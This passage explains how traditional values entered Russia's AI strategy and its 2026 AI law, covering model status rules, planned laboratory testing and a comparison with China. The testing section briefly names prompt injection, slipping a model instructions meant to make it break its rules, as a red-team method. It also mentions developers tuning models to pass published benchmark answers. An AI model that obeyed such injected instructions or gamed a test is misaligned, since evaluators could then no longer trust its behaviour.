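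Putin's claim that Western models have a cultural slant can be true even if his motive for making it is bad. Buyl and colleagues did find such a slant, and Dubow himself wrote that Putin's worry about Western-trained models was "well-founded", because they could threaten his rule. But Dubow objects to how Putin would fix the bias, and evidence that foreign models are biased does not show that the Kremlin would correct them fairly.

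Dubow also argued that Russia could not build competitive models because the invasion of Ukraine had driven out skilled people, sanctions had cut off advanced chips, and funding was short. The Kremlin had set aside 5.2 billion roubles, about $57 million, for AI research in 2024, while the American government had spent fifty times as much in 2022. He called Putin's plans for more supercomputers, university courses and funding necessary but "wholly insufficient".

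Putin had offered a partial answer in the speech itself. According to TASS, he said Russia was one of the few countries with its own language models and named GigaChat and YandexGPT. Their existence does not show that they are good, but a model can handle Russian literature well without being the best in the world. Developers can also align an existing model far more cheaply than build one. Dubow expected Russia to do this with Chinese models and become China's junior partner. Relying on Chinese models would meet Putin's objection to Western ethics but not his argument, which applies to any foreign model. In the reports of his speeches, he names only the West as a source of unwanted values.

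### Varfolomeeva on security doctrine

Anna Varfolomeeva, an analyst of Russian information operations, sees Russia's values policy as a matter of defence. Writing in Small Wars Journal about a March 2026 proposal to restrict foreign AI, she traced the idea to the 2011 and 2012 protests on Moscow's Bolotnaya Square. In her account, the protests convinced Putin that Western values could bring down a government. The 2014 Military Doctrine then listed information activity that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", especially among young people, as a military threat.

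Her other main evidence comes from *Military Thought*, a journal published under the Defence Ministry's oversight. Several of its 2023 articles treat people's beliefs as a "mental sphere" that the armed forces have to defend. She also argued that Russia uses abroad what it restricts at home, and cited OpenAI's finding that a network linked to the pro-Kremlin military blog Rybar had used ChatGPT to write propaganda for foreign audiences.

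This reading explains things that a purely cultural policy would not, such as Putin's talk of the "sovereignty of our thinking". Her claim that the generals had worked out their doctrine before large language models existed is weaker. It is true of the 2014 document, but the articles she relied on appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Varfolomeeva conceded that doctrine rarely turns directly into coordinated action, and she left open whether the various policies follow a central plan or come from institutions that think alike. A sceptic can also point to motives with no military source. Sber and Yandex gain customers if foreign rivals leave the market, and many governments protect national culture without treating it as a military matter. Articles by officers show what the army thinks about values, but they are poor evidence of why a digital ministry drafts a rule, and the rules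 themselves are better evidence. A cultural policy would test models on Russia's languages, literature and history, while a security policy would also control their answers about the state, the army and the war.

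## How traditional values entered Russia's AI strategy and law

In July 2026, Putin signed Russia's first law devoted to AI, which requires some Russian AI models to conform to traditional values. The national AI strategy he had approved almost seven years earlier started from different principles.

### The national AI strategy

Putin approved the strategy in October 2019 by Decree 490, *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation*. Its seven basic principles are human rights, security, transparency, technological sovereignty (relying mainly on Russian technology), close ties between research and industry, thrift, and competition among Russian organisations. They do not include traditional values. The human rights principle, listed first, includes rights "guaranteed by Russian and international laws", so the strategy accepted a standard from outside Russia, as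 Putin's speeches did at the time.

Putin amended the strategy in February 2024, less than three months after his speech on foreign values. The amended text adds a humanistic approach to the principles for regulating AI and treats human beings, their rights and their freedoms as the highest value, as Putin had done in 2019. It also defines a large foundation model as one with at least a billion parameters, the same threshold used in the 2026 law.

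The strategy runs to 2030, and a November 2026 proposal would extend it to 2036. The law firm Firm.One says the president approves the strategy under the new law. Putin could therefore add requirements on values to the next version without a vote in parliament.

### From the ministry's draft to the signed law

The Ministry of Digital Development published its draft law on 18 March 2026. The draft provided for sovereign, national and "trusted" models, training on Russian data, and possible limits on foreign systems. The proposal led Varfolomeeva to describe Russia's values policy as a matter of defence.

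Businesses objected, and the press reported a revision in May. A presidential council on civil law also found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The drafters dropped the ban on cross-border AI services, the category of trusted models and the rules on liability. They also made labelling AI content optional, as www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported in June.

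The government's bill then moved quickly. The State Duma's website announced on 25 June that the chamber's council had circulated it. CNews, a Russian technology site, reported that deputies passed the first reading on 7 July and finished all three readings within two days. That left them little time to discuss what traditional values would mean for a language model. Vesti reported that the upper house approved the law on 17 July, and the official portal published it with Putin's signature on 26 July.

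The law came into force on 1 September 2026, but its provisions on sovereign and national models take effect only on 1 March 2027, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). No model can hold either status before then. Existing systems have a transition period until September 2032, according to Denuo.

Limits on foreign models could still return. In July, Firm.One listed the March draft among the bills on which officials were continuing to work.

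### What the law requires of a model

The law's general principles include "consideration and respect" for traditional values, alongside human rights and technological independence, according to the Russian publisher Open Systems. The law also cites preserving these values as a reason for the state to support Russian models. Neither passage sets requirements for particular models, but a sovereign or national model must have official confirmation that it complies with Russian legislation and traditional values. The law leaves the confirmation procedure to the government.

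Only large foundation models can qualify. Such a model must have at least a billion parameters, be able to perform many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. Firm.One gives GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. The parameter threshold is low, since Denuo points out that businesses typically use models with three billion or more. But the law does not cover narrow systems, however large their effect on people. For example, a bank's credit-scoring model that rejects applicants with Central Asian names would still be subject only to the voluntary AI Ethics Code and ordinary law.

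Sovereign and national models must both have a developer under majority Russian control, and both must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. They differ in how much foreign technology they may contain. The developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage of development itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may include open-source foreign components, so a Russian company could start from a Chinese model such as Qwen or DeepSeek.

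Putin claims that foreign models carry foreign values, so this permission makes sense only if a Russian company can replace those values by training the model further. Editors at the Agency of Political News, a Russian opinion site, argued in August that further training can't fully remove a base model's original leanings and only makes them harder for users to reach. The research on subliminal learning gives them some support, because a model in that research acquired traits that nobody could see in its training data. But those traits did show up in the model's answers. If a foreign model's leanings show up in the same way, a good test of its answers could find them.

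### Whether the requirement is voluntary

No developer has to seek sovereign or national status for a model. The radio station Business FM reported in August that the values check would be voluntary, and a model without it may stay on the Russian market. The law does impose duties on developers of sovereign and national models, but these concern security measures, operating rules and technical documentation. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as wanting to give Russian AI "its own color". He also said that AI models must "fully correspond" to traditional values, which goes further than the law unless he meant only models with either status.

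The status brings large benefits, however, including state support, preference in public procurement and access to data from government information systems. Developers may also train sovereign and national models on copyrighted works that are freely available to the public, apparently without paying the authors. But a laboratory can test a model only after its developer has trained it, so a developer whose model failed the values check might find that it had copied millions of works without the protection it had expected.

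The government can also decide that only sovereign or national models may be used for certain purposes. Interfax mentions government information systems as one sensitive area. Digital Economy, an organisation that brings officials and technology companies together, named education and public services as the first areas where approved models would have priority. If the government reserved schools for such models, a company selling AI there would have to pass the values check or leave that market.

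*Sovereign Intelligence*, an article from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, describes Russia's policy as turning AI into "an instrument for imposing state ideology". This overstates the law today, because Russians can still choose a model that nobody has checked. The description would be much more accurate for a pupil whose school could use only approved models.

The Agency of Political News also objects that the law is anti-competitive, and expects it to secure a duopoly for two Russian companies, evidently Sber and Yandex. Firm.One's lawyers warn that high entry costs, state support and reserved markets could lead the competition authority to treat developers of approved models as dominant firms. That would give smaller rivals some protection, since Russian law forbids dominant firms from refusing access to data without good reason.

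### How laboratories would test a model

Officials and companies discussed a testing procedure in late July and early August. The cybersecurity site SecurityLab summarised the plan from a report in the business daily Vedomosti:

1. The developer checks its own model with a common method based on risk.
2. It applies for the status, submits its results and discloses the model's architecture and its filters for forbidden content.
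3. An accredited laboratory reviews the results and may test the model itself. It uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of scoring the answers. It also tries prompt injection, which means slipping the model instructions designed to make it break its own rules.
4. The laboratory sends its findings to a government commission on digitalisation, and the Ministry of Digital Development makes the final decision.

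CNews reported that several independent laboratories, rather than one appointed body, would do this work. A developer could then avoid a laboratory it considers unfair, but every application would still go to the same ministry in the end.

The standard is Decree 809, and officials do not plan a separate list of values for AI. The ministry would work out the criteria with the FSB, Russia's main security service, and FSTEC, an agency under the Defence Ministry that protects state information. Their involvement fits Varfolomeeva's view of the policy but does not prove it, because both agencies also check the technical security of software for government systems. Still, SecurityLab names no cultural or educational body among those drafting the criteria, which is odd because Putin cited Tolstoy and Chekhov when he introduced the policy.

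The weekly Argumenty Nedeli reported on 17 August that Yandex had presented the government with a concept for the benchmark, a national set of test tasks and model answers. Yandex denied this the same day and told RIA Novosti that it had only taken part in a discussion at the ministry, where it argued that the test's contents should be open.

In October, Tatyana Matveeva, the Kremlin official who had supported the AI Ethics Code in 2021, said at the Global Digital Forum that officials were still drafting the by-laws on model status and values, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. In August, SecurityLab had written that the hardest part was turning concepts such as justice, civic consciousness and historical memory into criteria that a laboratory could measure, which nobody had done.

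### An illustration: a mother's question

An invented test question shows the difficulty. A woman tells a model that her nineteen-year-old son wants to sign a contract to fight at the front, and asks whether she should talk him out of it. The model could answer in at least four ways, and the table compares each with the values in Decree 809.

| The model's answer | Values in its favour | Why a tester might fail it |
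|---|---|---|
| It urges her to dissuade him because he could be killed | Life, a strong family | It discourages service to the Fatherland |
| It tells her to be proud and let him go | Patriotism, service to the Fatherland | It passes over the danger to his life |
| It explains the risks and the reasons for serving, and leaves the choice to the family | Dignity, human rights and freedoms | It treats service as one option among others |
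| It declines to answer | None | It gives no help to someone who asked for it |

The tester has to decide which answers pass, and the decree does not rank life against service. If only the second answer passes, developers will learn from the benchmark that service outweighs life, or the reverse if only the first passes. Passing the first three would avoid imposing a ranking, but the question would then no longer distinguish a patriotic model from a pacifist one.

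A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester must also decide how many times to ask it and how many unacceptable answers to allow. The separate requirement to comply with Russian legislation is easier to apply, because the tester can consult statutes and court decisions.

### Whether benchmarks can make the standard precise

The values test is too vague to apply when values conflict. Critics can use this example to argue that no one can apply it at all, but many questions involve no conflict. A model that encourages a depressed teenager to commit suicide violates the values of life, mercy and humanism. A model that denies the siege of Leningrad took place violates historical memory. Testers with very different politics could agree that both answers fail.

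For harder cases, experts whom Vedomosti interviewed proposed a single set of test questions, rules to make results reproducible, and new tests whenever a developer updates a model. These measures would keep a model from passing in one laboratory and failing in another, but they would not show that the result was right. If the official answer was that the mother should be proud, every laboratory would mark down a model that urged caution, applying the opinion of whoever wrote that answer.

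A panel of experts could help if its members first judged the answers separately. The decree would probably be clear enough to test where nearly all of them agreed. If they split, as they might well over the mother's question, the benchmark should accept several answers or leave the question out. The test would be narrower, but developers would have less reason to dispute it. If the panel instead settled splits by majority vote, it would be ranking the values itself, a task that Decree 809 did not give to anyone.

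If the ministry met Yandex's demand for openness by publishing the questions and the approved answers, citizens could see which value it preferred and argue about the choice. But developers could then train their models to give the approved answers to those particular questions. The ministry could reduce that risk by publishing the marking rules and many examples while keeping some questions secret.

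Russian officials are also trying to clarify the values themselves. In early November, the politician Nina Ostanina said the Duma and the Justice Ministry were drafting a bill to explain what traditional values are, Kommersant reported. Ten days later, Vesti reported that a planned bill on patriotic education would rank the values in Decree 809. Patriotism, the continuity of generations and responsibility for the fate of the Fatherland would come first, according to Life.ru.

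If the laboratories adopted that ranking, answers to the mother's question would be much easier to mark. A model would fail if it advised her to keep her son at home, because that answer places life above patriotism. The standard would be more precise but less humanist, since life, dignity and human rights would all rank below duties to the country. That would reverse the order in the AI Ethics Code, where the rights of the individual have the greatest value. It would also be hard to reconcile with the amended AI strategy and Article 2 of the constitution, which both give human beings the highest place.

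### Comparison with China

China has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. The official list of these values, which includes harmony, justice and patriotism, is about as abstract as Russia's. The main difference is that China's rule covers services offered to the public in mainland China, while the Russian law only sets a condition for a status that developers can decline. Dubow's 2023 prediction that Russia would follow the Chinese pattern was therefore only partly right. The planned tests resemble China's, but Russia has not made them a condition of entering the market.

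Chinese regulators have also gone further in making their standard measurable. They did this largely by listing forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system, and by setting the numerical limits that Dubow described. A state can therefore test for values without defining them well if it tests for something simpler. Russian officials could do the same. A pass mark is much easier to write for statements about the army or the war than for mercy or justice, so such a test would probably measure loyalty to the state better than most of the values in the decree.
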